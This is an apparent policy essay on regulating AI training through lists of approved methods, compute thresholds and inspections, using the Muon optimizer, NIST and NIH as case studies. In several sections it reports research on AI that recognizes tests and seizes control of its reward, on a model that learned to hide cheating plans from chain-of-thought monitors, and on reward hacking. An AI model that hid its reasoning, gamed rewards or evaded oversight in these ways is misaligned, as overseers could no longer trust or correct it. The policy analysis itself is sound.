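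As research continued, companies would have more to gain by cheating. Suppose that published methods become three times as efficient each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, and that the list stays the same. After three years, the best published methods would be 27 times as efficient as the listed ones. A company that secretly used them in a legal run of 10^24 FLOP could get the results of a run of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP with listed methods. The company could look up these methods under the substitute form, whereas under a research ban it would first have to invent them in secret or obtain them from someone who had.

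Open research would help inspectors enforce an approved-method rule, because they could compare what a developer submits with published descriptions of training methods, and often with working code. Inspectors enforcing a research ban may instead have to recognize a method that nobody has described. Public experiments would also give regulators some idea of how much compute a new method saves before they decide whether to approve it.

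Open research is a bigger problem for models that already exist. Someone could download a model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and legally improve it with a newly published post-training method, using less than 10^22 FLOP. Nobody would check the method, because the run would be too small. The research limits in the MIRI draft would make such methods rarer. Without those limits, a government worried about small modifications of powerful models would need a lower threshold for post-training.

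### Freezing capability or steering developers

A government might use an approved list to try to freeze the capability that developers can get from a given amount of compute, so that a FLOP limit stays effective. Or it might try to steer developers toward methods that produce safer models, even if those methods are new.

The two purposes require different lists. To freeze capability, regulators can approve the methods in use on a certain date and then refuse any new method that produces more capable models with the same compute. They don't have to decide whether each method is safe, because they are relying on the FLOP limit to restrict how capable the resulting models are. The Whitelist that MIRI describes is a list of this kind. It could include methods that make models hard to control, if developers used them before the agreement, and exclude a new method that makes models easier to control.

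Regulators who want to steer developers have to judge what kind of model a method tends to produce. They might remove a familiar method from the approved list or add a new one that uses more compute. Two lines of work in AI safety suggest criteria they could use, although neither proposes such a list.

#### Long-term planning agents

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a 2024 *Science* article, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues proposed banning long-term planning agents, which they define as algorithms designed to choose plans by how well the plans serve a goal over a long period. Their main concern is reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to get as much reward as it can. A sufficiently capable agent trained this way might find that the surest way to keep receiving reward is to take control of whatever supplies it and stop people from interfering.

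Cohen and colleagues argue that testing, the usual way governments deal with dangerous products, would not work for sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. Such an agent might recognize a test and behave well until it ended, and a test that gave it a real opportunity to seize control would be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should prohibit developers from building these agents and should also control the resources needed to build them.

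This would ban a way of building AI, no matter how familiar the method is. Reinforcement learning is decades old, so a list of approved methods meant to freeze capability would probably include it. A list based on the argument in *Science* would have to leave out some uses of it, perhaps by approving reinforcement learning only for short tasks. Regulators would then have to decide how long a task may be. A short limit would rule out more useful training now than in 2024, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models for long jobs such as writing software.

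An approved list could make the ban easier to apply. Cohen and colleagues define the agents partly by what their algorithms are designed to do, and a developer might dispute whether a system fits that definition. With a list, inspectors would only have to check whether the developer had used an approved procedure. The list might still miss an agent that someone assembles from permitted parts, for example by putting a model trained to imitate people into a program that repeatedly prompts it to plan.

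#### Readable reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues argue that this gives people a valuable way to supervise AI, because a person or another model can read the reasoning and look for signs of harmful intent. The method is imperfect, since a model can leave things out, but on hard problems today's models often need the written steps as a kind of working memory, which makes it harder for them to hide all their reasoning.

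Korbak and colleagues warn that changes in training could remove this advantage. Developers might adopt architectures that reason in long strings of numbers instead of words. They might reward models for reasoning that looks good, which could teach the models to write reasoning that pleases the reader. Heavy reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers might also make the text drift from ordinary language, because nothing in the training keeps it readable.

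Experimental evidence supports the concern about rewards. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it when its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to hide its plans but kept cheating, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was solved.

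Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. They do not call for a law, but a regulator could turn part of their advice into one by excluding architectures with hidden reasoning, and rewards based on the content of the reasoning, from the list of approved methods. Gradual drift in the language of a model's reasoning would be harder to prevent this way. The drift may depend on how long a developer applies an otherwise acceptable method, so inspectors would need to test the model as well as check the code.

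Steering fits the substitute form fairly well. A company that found a safer method would have a reason to publish its evidence and ask regulators to add the method to the approved list, whereas a ban on research could prevent the discovery. But a safer method may also be more efficient, in which case regulators who approved it would also have to lower the FLOP limit.

### Caps and licenses that leave methods alone

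Other proposals try to control large training runs without naming methods, most simply by capping compute. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 proposal, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, defines "algorithmic improvement" to cover advances in algorithms, architectures and techniques. The treaty would set a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Its members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, so governments would respond to better methods by changing the number.

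A compute cap is easier to check than a list of approved methods, but governments have to keep lowering the cap as methods improve. A list delays that problem for as long as inspectors can keep better methods out of the runs they monitor.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a higher cap, with regulation below it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that his cap is 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the strict threshold in the MIRI draft, and that developers would need a license above 10^25 FLOP. Developers of the most capable and dangerous systems would have to provide extensive guarantees that the systems are safe and controllable. Aguirre would also limit the computing power used to run AI models, which a list of approved training methods would not govern.

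Aguirre also wants to steer developers, but his rules would depend on the kind of system they build. He is most worried about AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, and he would hold its developers strictly liable for harm, meaning they would pay even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from that liability. All developers could use any training method, but they would have a financial reason to avoid combining all three traits.

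Scholefield and colleagues would rely more on audits. Their conditional AI safety treaty would set a compute threshold, and government AI safety institutes would periodically examine models above it during development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to ensure development paused. Other auditors would examine the developer's security and management.

| Proposal | Level at which the rules apply | What decides whether a run may proceed |
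|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Approval above 10^22 FLOP, ban above 10^24 | Approved methods and the consent of American and Chinese inspectors |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 FLOP | Size of the run |
| Aguirre | License above 10^25 FLOP, ban above 10^27 | Guarantees of safety and control |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Set by AI safety institutes | Audits during development |

Audits test the model, so they could reveal a dangerous ability even if it came from familiar methods. But Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make such tests reliable and comprehensive, and they quote the UK's institute as saying its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. An approved list determines which methods a run may use without relying on those tests. Governments could use both, as in the MIRI draft, which combines the Whitelist with monitoring and the power to pause a run.

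The conditional treaty leaves some room for a rule on methods, because its safety institutes could add other measures to the compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues repeat Heim and Koessler's warning that architectures and training algorithms are "hard to quantify." This is a serious obstacle to a numerical threshold but a smaller one to a list of approved methods, since inspectors can identify a method without quantifying it. Regulators would still need a number to decide how far to lower the FLOP limit when they approve a more efficient method.

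## Writing the list and deciding what to add

The MIRI draft does not specify what its Whitelist would contain. Whoever writes the list has to decide which parts of training it covers, how precisely to describe each method, and what evidence is enough to add a new one. A list that is too loose lets developers gain a lot of efficiency without breaking any rule, while one that is too strict makes them ask permission for changes that don't affect safety.

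### Which parts of training to cover

The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" is a sensible starting checklist, but a drafter would have to treat its items differently.

The architecture and the optimizer clearly belong on a list meant to freeze capability. Both affect how much capability a developer gets from each FLOP, and a few equations are usually enough to describe them.

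The tokenizer matters less, and developers often build a new one for each project. For *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) built one with 8,192 fragments from the text collected for a set of small experiments. A list of permitted tokenizers would delay anyone who wanted to train on a new language, so approving the procedure for building tokenizers makes more sense.

Parallelism methods, which divide a run's work among many chips, mostly change how quickly the run finishes. MIRI worries about those that would allow training on small, scattered clusters. But a company that uses such a method to avoid inspectors won't submit its code to them, so the list could probably leave parallelism out.

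Data is the hardest item, and Scher expects an agreement would struggle to define and classify improvements in it. He suggests restricting the amount of AI-generated text, the models that may generate it, or the subjects the data covers. He also mentions capping code at perhaps 5 percent of the training data, to keep models from becoming good at AI research. Inspectors could check these limits by sampling and counting, but they would not stop a developer from finding a better way to pick out useful web pages.

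A developer using reinforcement learning chooses tasks and rewards as well as an algorithm. The same algorithm can train one model to solve short math problems and another to run a business for a month. A list meant to steer developers toward safer models would therefore have to cover all three.

MIRI's definition does not mention settings, the numbers a developer picks before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing only the learning rate in a recipe many researchers had copied from OpenAI's GPT-3 made a model with 100 million parameters train up to twice as fast. No regulator could sensibly forbid this kind of tuning, so it would be better to set the FLOP limit on the assumption that developers will tune the listed methods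 well.

### One substitution at three levels of detail

Suppose regulators wrote their list in 2024, when nearly every language model developer used the AdamW optimizer, and that a company now wants to use Muon instead.

For each parameter, AdamW keeps a running average of recent gradients, which show how to change the parameter to reduce the error, and a running average of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so that all parameters move by roughly similar amounts. It also shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, a technique called weight decay.

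Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in a 2024 blog post, works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. It keeps a running average of the matrix's gradients, M, which we can write as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strength of the update in each of several independent directions. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, so the update is about equally strong in all these directions. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers still use AdamW for some parts of the model, such as the layers that turn tokens into numbers.

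*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported that Muon was about twice as efficient as AdamW. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the research, says Muon matched AdamW with about 52 percent of the training compute. If that holds at the MIRI draft's strict threshold, a company that switched to Muon could use 10^24 FLOP to match the results of about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP with AdamW.

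Whether the company may switch depends on how the list describes AdamW.

A list entry could approve a family of methods. An entry for "optimizers that use gradients" would include Muon, so developers would keep its full speedup. A narrower entry could use the distinction Wen and colleagues draw between optimizers that adjust each parameter separately, like AdamW, and those that work on matrices, like Muon. After careful tuning, the optimizers in AdamW's group were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW, while the matrix group reached about 1.3 times in models with up to 520 million parameters. An entry for AdamW's group would therefore exclude the faster methods. But this comparison was published in 2025, too late for someone drafting a list in 2024.

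The narrower family also blocks some harmless uses. Muon stores one running average where AdamW stores two, so it needs half as much memory for them (*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, 2026). A company might want Muon just to save memory.

**An entry could name an algorithm.** An entry for AdamW, defined by its formula, would exclude Muon. A company could write its own code and run it on any chip, as long as the code computes the formula. But regulators would regularly face new cases. Researchers proposed at least four variants of Muon between May and October 2026: *Muown* (2026), Muon-SW, *Musec* (2026) and *Monarch-Muon* (2026).

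Some variants are hard to tell from ordinary tuning. At each step, Muon's weight decay multiplies the parameters by 1 − η_t λ, where η_t is the current learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. Muon-SW multiplies them by 1 − η_t² λ / η_max instead, where η_max is the highest learning rate in the run. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), which introduced the variant, describes it as a change of "just a few lines of code." Muon-SW could be called a new algorithm, or Muon with a λ that falls along with the learning rate. If the entry for Muon allows λ to change during a run, Muon-SW is already permitted. Each entry would therefore have to state which numbers may vary and how.

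If regulators approve the exact code of one version of a program, they exclude almost everything else, including the Muon optimizer, bug fixes, security patches and updates for new chips. They would then have to either approve thousands of trivial changes or make developers work with faulty software.

| Entry on the list | What it lets through | Harmless changes it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Any optimizer that uses gradients | Muon and all its variants | Very few |
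| Optimizers that adjust each parameter separately | Relatives of AdamW with modest gains | Muon used only to save memory |
| AdamW, defined by its formula | Gains from better settings | Variants with little or no gain |
| One version of a program | Almost nothing | Bug fixes and updates for new chips |

For architectures and optimizers, the best compromise seems to be an entry that names an algorithm and states ranges for its settings. Entries for tokenizers could be broader, because less is at stake.

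### Listing what is allowed or what is forbidden

A list of forbidden methods would be shorter and would leave most developers alone, but regulators would always lag behind new methods. If they had forbidden Muon by name in early 2025, a developer could have switched to *NorMuon*, which adds a separate learning rate for each neuron. Forbidding all matrix-based optimizers would have prevented this, but it would also have banned methods that nobody had yet examined, as an approved list does.

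Scher considers a similar choice for models, since an agreement might let chips run only certain models to prevent illegal research. He leans toward a list of permitted models because it is so hard to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Much the same is true of training methods. Mistakes are also easier to correct under an approved list, because a regulator who has held up a harmless method can still approve it.

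A workable rule might approve architectures, optimizers and reinforcement learning algorithms by name. It might leave data mostly unrestricted, because nobody could list every acceptable way to choose web pages, and forbid a few things such as large amounts of text generated by a more powerful model.

### Combinations and changes during a run

Even a short list of five architectures, five optimizers, four tokenizer procedures, ten ways of preparing data and four reinforcement learning algorithms would allow 4,000 different recipes, and regulators could test only a small fraction of them. They could approve complete recipes instead, but then a company that wanted to use last year's optimizer with this year's architecture would have to apply for approval, even if both already appeared in approved recipes.

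One solution is to let developers use listed methods together or in sequence, provided that each stays as the list describes it. A typical Muon run already does this by using AdamW for some of the parameters. A company could also pre-train a model with AdamW and fine-tune it with Muon. NorMuon would not qualify, because it blends ideas from Muon and Adam, the older algorithm behind AdamW, into a new formula. This rule is easy to apply, but two listed methods could still work unexpectedly well together, so regulators would need to include some margin for that in the FLOP limit.

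Changes during a run are easier to handle if the developer plans them. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a run with a fixed rule for sudden jumps in the gradients. If the gradients' overall size went above 5, the program skipped the next five updates. This happened twice in about 64,000 steps. An inspector could approve such a rule along with the rest of the code, and could approve scheduled changes the same way. According to *Musec*, one popular program for training small models raises the learning rate by 52 percent, doubles the amount of data per step and widens the model's attention window, all at once.

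The draft's pre-approved modifications could include lowering the learning rate, dropping a faulty batch of data or going back to an earlier copy of the model, so that developers can deal with problems nobody foresaw. Switching optimizers or adding a new source of data would require fresh approval. Regulators might also limit how many changes a developer can make, since many small changes could turn an approved method into one they haven't approved.

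### Admission by date

The simplest rule is to approve any method that existed by a certain date. A company could prove this with a published paper, public code or dated internal records. Since many companies keep their best methods secret, regulators might give them a few months to submit confidential descriptions, and reject any later claim that a secret method existed by that date.

A cut-off date leaves little room for lobbying and doesn't require regulators to predict what a method will do, but they have to decide what it means for a method to have "existed" by that date. On January 1, 2025, Muon existed as a method for small models. Liu and colleagues had not yet published the two changes they considered crucial for larger ones: adding weight decay and adjusting the size of the updates. Kimi K2, a leading model from Moonshot that used a further variant, came out later that year. If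 the list covered every published idea, a January 1 cut-off would have admitted the original Muon but not the version that worked at scale. If it covered only methods already used in a large run, it would have admitted neither.

This test's other weakness is that it never admits new methods. That suits a short freeze, but over ten years it would also keep out methods that make models safer or save electricity without making them more capable.

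### Admission by efficiency

Regulators could instead admit new methods that don't raise efficiency much. They would train models of several sizes with the new method and with the best listed one, and plot the error against the FLOP used. If the listed method needs C_old FLOP to reach a certain error and the new one needs C_new, the efficiency gain is e = C_old / C_new. Regulators might admit any method with e below 1.05.

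Regulators should always compare each new method with the original list. If they used the latest list instead, fifteen successive gains of 5 percent would each pass and together double the efficiency of the approved methods.

It is hard to measure e. Researchers have studied Muon more closely than almost any other recent training method, and they still disagree about its value of e. The table shows their estimates and the strict threshold regulators would need if they approved Muon and wanted to keep capability at the same level. Besides the work of Liu and Wen, the table includes a paper titled *Muon* (2025) and *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025).

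| Source | Muon compared with AdamW | Strict threshold, if now 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | About 2 times as efficient | 5 × 10^23 |
| *Muon* | Needs 48–52 percent of the FLOP | About 5 × 10^23 |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | Needs 10–15 percent fewer tokens | 8.5–9 × 10^23 |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters, 1.1 times at 1.2 billion | 7–9 × 10^23 |

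A regulator who relied on the first figure would halve the limit, but a cut of about a tenth would be enough if Wen and colleagues' figure for larger models is right.

Part of the disagreement comes from tuning. Researchers often spend more effort on the settings of their own method than on those of the method they compare it with, and Wen and colleagues think many reported twofold gains reflect a weak baseline. Xin measured this effect for Muon-SW, a new version of Muon. Muon-SW seemed 1.52 times as efficient as Muon when both used the same settings, but only 1.03 times as efficient after Xin tuned each separately.

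That kind of error exaggerates a new method's gain, but under an approved-method rule, companies would want the gain to look small. A company could tune the listed method carefully and the new one badly. A method with a gain of 1.5 might then pass a test meant to stop it. Regulators would have to do the tuning themselves or pay a rival laboratory to do it.

They would also have to decide which measure to use when comparing methods. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every main comparison that gave both the same amount of data. AdamW did better on language models when the two were compared by training time, because the standard Muon code spent over half of that time on the optimizer. Training time may matter more to a company, but FLOP is the right basis for comparison if the rule limits FLOP.

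### Why small tests can mislead

Training small models is the least compute-intensive way to measure a gain. Xin's study used a single, fairly old graphics chip, and by the usual rule of thumb its largest run took about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly six million times less than the MIRI draft's strict threshold. Even the largest runs by Wen and colleagues used roughly 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about 700 times less than that threshold.

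The gain from a training method can grow or shrink as models get larger. Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank with size, while *Muon* reported that it grew slightly. Xin found that the small advantage Muon-SW kept after tuning grew by about 40 percent as models became eight times larger, although the results for the larger sizes come from only one run per setting. Scher cites research by Gundlach and colleagues which found that several of the most important innovations in AI training help by different amounts at different scales. A regulator who saw a 3 percent gain in small models therefore could not safely assume the same gain in large ones.

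The length of training matters too. Muon did best in Wen and colleagues' shorter runs, but two other optimizers, Soap and Kron, overtook it when training used eight times the usual amount of data. Rankings also changed within a run as the learning rate fell, so regulators could not save money by stopping the test early. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reported a different ranking, with AdEMAMix and MARS far ahead at the largest scale. Wen and colleagues suspect that the other study's smaller batches, meaning less data per step, explain much of the difference.

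Some slowdowns become serious only in very large models. *Dion* (2025) estimated that in a run like that of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, Muon would take around 24 seconds per step on one group of matrices, or about nine months over the run's million or so steps. But engineers can solve such problems. According to PyTorch, Zhipu AI has since used Muon to pre-train GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters. A regulator who had approved Muon in 2025 because it seemed impractical for large models would have been wrong within about a year.

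The best remedy is to test at the largest size the law allows. This is affordable under the MIRI draft, since ten runs at the strict threshold would cost around ten million dollars and allow some tuning of both methods. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP like Aguirre's, a single test run might cost a billion dollars. A full-size test also carries some risk, since a much more efficient method could produce the kind of model the limit is meant to prevent. Regulators could start small, increase the compute tenfold at a time, and stop as soon as the gain exceeded what the rule allows.

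### Admission by evidence of safety

A regulator who wants to steer developers toward safer models needs a different kind of evidence. The obvious way to get it is to train two models that differ only in training method and compare how they behave. OpenAI's study of a model that learned to hide its plans to cheat did roughly this, and produced a clear result for one method and one kind of misbehavior.

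It is much harder to show that a method is safe in general, because tests of finished models remain unreliable. Small models may also be too weak to deceive anyone, so a method could look safe at the size regulators can most easily test. Good results in such tests are a reason to keep considering a method, but I doubt they should be enough to approve it.

A drafter could combine the three tests. A cut-off date would settle the first list quickly, later methods would have to pass the efficiency test, and evidence of danger would be grounds for refusing or removing a method. Evidence that a method makes models safer could justify adding it even if its efficiency gain is larger than the test allows, with a lower FLOP limit to offset the gain.

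### Who decides

Under the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body could change the Whitelist, but either the United States or China could veto a change. The two governments would jointly appoint the body's Director-General to a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall the person.

The vetoes apply to removals as well as additions. If a listed method turned out to be dangerous, a country whose companies relied on it could keep it on the list. Either country could also block a method that mainly helped the other's companies. For example, an American government might have seen little reason to approve the Muon optimizer in 2025. Wen and colleagues wrote that year that most leading models still used another optimizer, AdamW. The notable exception they named was Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot trained with a version of Muon.

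The draft lets the Director-General change some rules immediately, for up to 30 days, when waiting would create a security risk. This emergency power covers the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research, but the draft does not mention the Whitelist there. In an emergency, the Director-General could lower the threshold for everyone but might not be able to suspend the method that caused the problem. Adding emergency removals from the Whitelist to this power would be an easy fix.

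Making sure that the experts use good judgment is harder. In an online discussion of the draft, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen said he expected that the committee deciding which research to restrict would face a lot of pressure to restrict less. He thought it would be "very easy to pretend you've drawn a good boundary, but you haven't," and he asked for examples of institutions that had developed unclear policies well despite such pressure.

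Benson-Tilsen also offered some tests for the boundary, which he called bad ideas meant to inspire better ones. Researchers might have to declare a specific task, such as predicting how proteins interact. A system might have to fail when someone removes its specialized knowledge. Or regulators might ban any system that other researchers can copy into a new field with good results. This last test could help with an approved list, because regulators could quickly admit a method for reading medical scans if it didn't work on anything else. But the test depends on someone having tried the method in other fields. The Transformer's inventors introduced it mainly as a translation system, and other researchers took some time to find out how much else it could do.

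The person who replied from MIRI said "we don't have good answers" about the details of Article VIII, and thought it fairly likely that they would spend a couple of months on the problem. Scher's 2026 paper on verification still leaves open which research an agreement should restrict. The exchange with MIRI was about research, but the committee that writes an approved list would face the same pressure, with companies asking it to add particular methods.

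### Approved algorithms in cryptography

The US government already has a rule of this kind for encryption. Anyone may invent, publish or sell an encryption algorithm, but federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive unclassified information have to choose from algorithms approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The entries on NIST's list resemble the named-algorithm level in the Muon example. NIST defines each algorithm mathematically, and companies can write the code however they like. Accredited laboratories then check whether a product gives the right outputs for a set of test inputs.

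NIST chooses major algorithms through open competitions. In 1997 it asked for a successor to the Data Encryption Standard, whose keys had become too easy for computers to guess. It accepted 15 candidates in 1998 and narrowed them to five in 1999, while cryptographers around the world, including the competing teams, tried to break them. In October 2000 it picked Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

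The next big competition was for algorithms that could withstand a quantum computer. NIST issued the call in December 2016, and 69 candidates entered the first round a year later. In February 2022, Ward Beullens showed how to break one of the finalists, a signature scheme called Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, NIST chose four algorithms to standardize and kept four others, including SIKE, for further study. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke a version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. By then, SIKE had survived more than four years of public review. NIST published its first three finished standards in August 2024.

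The competitions are a partial answer to Benson-Tilsen's request for examples. NIST made difficult technical decisions in public, and outsiders caught serious mistakes before approval. But NIST has also failed in the way he fears. In 2006, it approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which the National Security Agency had promoted. The next year, two Microsoft researchers pointed out that the generator's designer could have built in a secret way to predict its output. NIST withdrew it from the list only after documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion.

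An AI regulator could copy the open competitions, but its list would serve a different purpose. NIST wants the best algorithm, and agencies want to use it. A list meant to freeze AI capability has to exclude methods because they work too well, so the companies it binds always have a reason to get around it. Training methods are also harder to evaluate. Anyone can run the attack on SIKE and see that it works, whereas experts can study Muon for well over a year and still disagree about whether it saves half the compute or a tenth.

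The slow pace of setting standards is also a problem. NIST took nearly five years to standardize AES and almost eight to publish its first quantum-resistant standards. The Muon optimizer went from a blog post to use in training a leading model in less than one year. A slow process does little harm if the aim is to freeze capability, but it would be a serious drawback for a regulator who wanted developers to adopt safer methods quickly.

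### Certified organisms in genetic research

The biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 proposed matching the precautions for each experiment to its risk. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this idea into guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and sorted the rest by the containment they needed. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, and biological containment had three, which depended on the organism.

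The biological levels worked much like an approved list with a threshold. Researchers used a vector, such as a small ring of DNA, to carry foreign DNA into a host, usually a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. They could use standard strains for low-risk experiments, but riskier experiments required a host and vector that NIH had certified as unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The middle level required that no more than one cell in 100 million be able to preserve the foreign DNA in natural conditions.

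No host met that standard when the guidelines came out. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, had been working on a weakened strain that could not build its cell wall without a chemical supplied in the laboratory. He named it χ1776, for the American bicentennial, and NIH certified it later in 1976.

The system also showed how honest researchers can break the rules when only named items are allowed. In early 1977, a team in San Francisco cloned the rat gene for insulin with a vector called pBR322, which NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified vector. NIH certified pBR322 that summer, and it became one of the most widely used tools in the field. A developer who trained a model with a method still awaiting approval might likewise have to delete the model, at a much higher cost.

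NIH began to relax its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the experiments were less dangerous than many had feared. This is encouraging if you worry that an approved list can only grow stricter. The guidelines formally covered only institutions with NIH funding, though many companies followed them voluntarily.

Curtiss and NIH could measure the property they cared about, which AI regulators cannot do. A laboratory can count how many bacteria survive without a nutrient, and a strain that cannot live outside the laboratory will die there whatever gene it carries. No training method has a built-in weakness of this kind. The same optimizer can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one, depending on the compute, the data and the tasks. Biologists could also learn about the risks by working with weakened organisms first, but finding out whether a training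 method is dangerous at full scale may require the run that regulators want to prevent.

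## Setting the threshold while research continues

Even a well-written list leaves small runs free to use new methods, and if the list replaces restrictions on publication, researchers will keep publishing those methods. Eventually a small, uninspected run using new methods will produce as capable a model as the largest legal run using listed ones. How soon this happens depends on how far apart the two thresholds are and how fast methods improve.

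### When small runs catch up

Let M be the monitored threshold, S the strict threshold, and g the factor by which the best published methods become more efficient each year. After t years, a run of M FLOP with those methods does what M × g^t FLOP would have done at the start. It matches a run at the strict threshold with listed methods when M × g^t = S, which gives

t = ln(S/M) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The MIRI draft sets M at 10^22 FLOP and S at 10^24, a hundredfold gap. If methods become three times as efficient each year, small runs catch up after 4.2 years. If they become ten times as efficient, it takes two years. The draft's thresholds for post-training are only a factor of ten apart, so these times halve to 2.1 years and one year.

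The list still has some effect after that, because without it developers could use the new methods at the strict threshold, with a hundred times as much compute as in an uninspected run. The list therefore freezes the capability of the best legal model for t years, then keeps it t years behind what a FLOP limit alone would allow. To extend the freeze, regulators would have to start dividing the monitored threshold by g every year.

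A model at the catch-up point is not necessarily dangerous. If a dangerous model would take D FLOP with the listed methods, an uninspected run reaches that level after ln(D/M)/ln(g) years. For D = 10^26, that is 8.4 years at the threefold rate and four years at the tenfold rate. Uninspected runs may well catch up some time before they become dangerous, since MIRI did not consider the leading models of 2025 dangerous. But MIRI also thought those models might be close to some dangerous capabilities, and nobody knows D, so a cautious regulator would plan around S.

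### What sixteen chips can do

The MIRI draft allows clusters outside monitored facilities to have the capacity of at most 16 H100s. At their rated speed, 16 H100s perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in 730 days. The table shows how long they would need, using the best published methods, to match a 10^24 FLOP run that uses listed methods.

| Years after the list begins | Methods improve 3-fold a year | Methods improve 10-fold a year |
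|---|---|---|
| 0 | 730 days | 730 days |
| 1 | 243 days | 73 days |
| 2 | 81 days | 7.3 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 18 hours |
| 4 | 9 days | 2 hours |

Real training runs are two or three times slower than the rated speed suggests, which helps only a little. At a third of the rated speed, each figure in the threefold column would be reached one year later.

A run that takes more than 7.3 days at full speed exceeds 10^22 FLOP, so it is illegal without approval. But inspectors don't visit clusters this small, and MIRI concedes that monitoring them reliably probably isn't possible. MIRI hoped that a run of 730 days might attract attention because nobody has trained a model for that long. After two years of threefold annual progress, the same result would take 81 days, which is an ordinary length for a training run. Enforcement could therefore fail about two years before small runs legally catch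 up under the formula.

Faster chips don't change the table, because the draft limits a cluster's total capacity. If a new chip is twice as fast as an H100, a cluster outside a monitored facility may contain only eight of them. But faster chips do make the permitted cluster cheaper. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) cites data showing that chips deliver about 1.3 times as much training performance per dollar each year. At that rate, the permitted cluster, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would cost around $175,000 after four years and $36,000 after ten. Many more people could afford one, and it would take up less space and use less power.

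This is a fairly weak argument for slowing chip development. When methods improve threefold a year and chips improve 1.3-fold, better methods account for about four-fifths of the fall in the cost of reaching a given capability, on a logarithmic scale.

### Lowering the monitored threshold

Each tenfold cut in the monitored threshold adds 2.1 years to the freeze at the threefold rate and one year at the tenfold rate. A regulator could start with a lower threshold or reduce it on a schedule.

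Lower thresholds are harder to enforce because smaller runs need fewer chips. One H100 at its rated speed reaches 10^21 FLOP in about 12 days and 10^20 in little more than a day. If the government lowered the threshold to 10^21 but still left clusters of 16 chips unmonitored, only honest developers would apply for approval, since anyone else could finish an illegal run in under a day. To enforce the new threshold, inspectors would have to keep track of single chips in offices and university departments. A later paper, *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), gives a natural end point: controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible once someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer graphics card.

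Lowering the threshold also subjects more research to the approved list. If it fell from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP, experiments between those sizes would newly need approval, and inspectors would have to reject any that used a new architecture because it isn't listed. If regulators kept lowering the threshold to keep up with research, the list would gradually become a restriction on research, which it is supposed to avoid when it's used in place of research restrictions. Regulators could exempt experiments, but the same small training run can be an experiment and also produce a finished model.

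### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a total gain of 22,000-fold. Most later estimates are higher. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from the AI research group Epoch AI, collects several of them, including one from 2025 by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and another from that year by Ho and other colleagues. The newsletter's own best guess is tenfold a year, including post-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate.

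| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Years to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 4.2 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× | 1.1 to 1.7 |

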